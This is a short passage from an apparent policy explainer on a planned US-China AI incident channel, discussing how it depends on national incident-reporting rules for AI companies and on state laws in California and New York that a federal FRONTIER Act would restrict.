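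The channel also depends on each government learning about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report incidents. California already requires this, and New York will from January, but the FRONTIER Act would block new state requirements of this kind. Unless Congress requires reporting nationally, the federal government may have to rely on the kind of state laws that the AI industry has tried to override.
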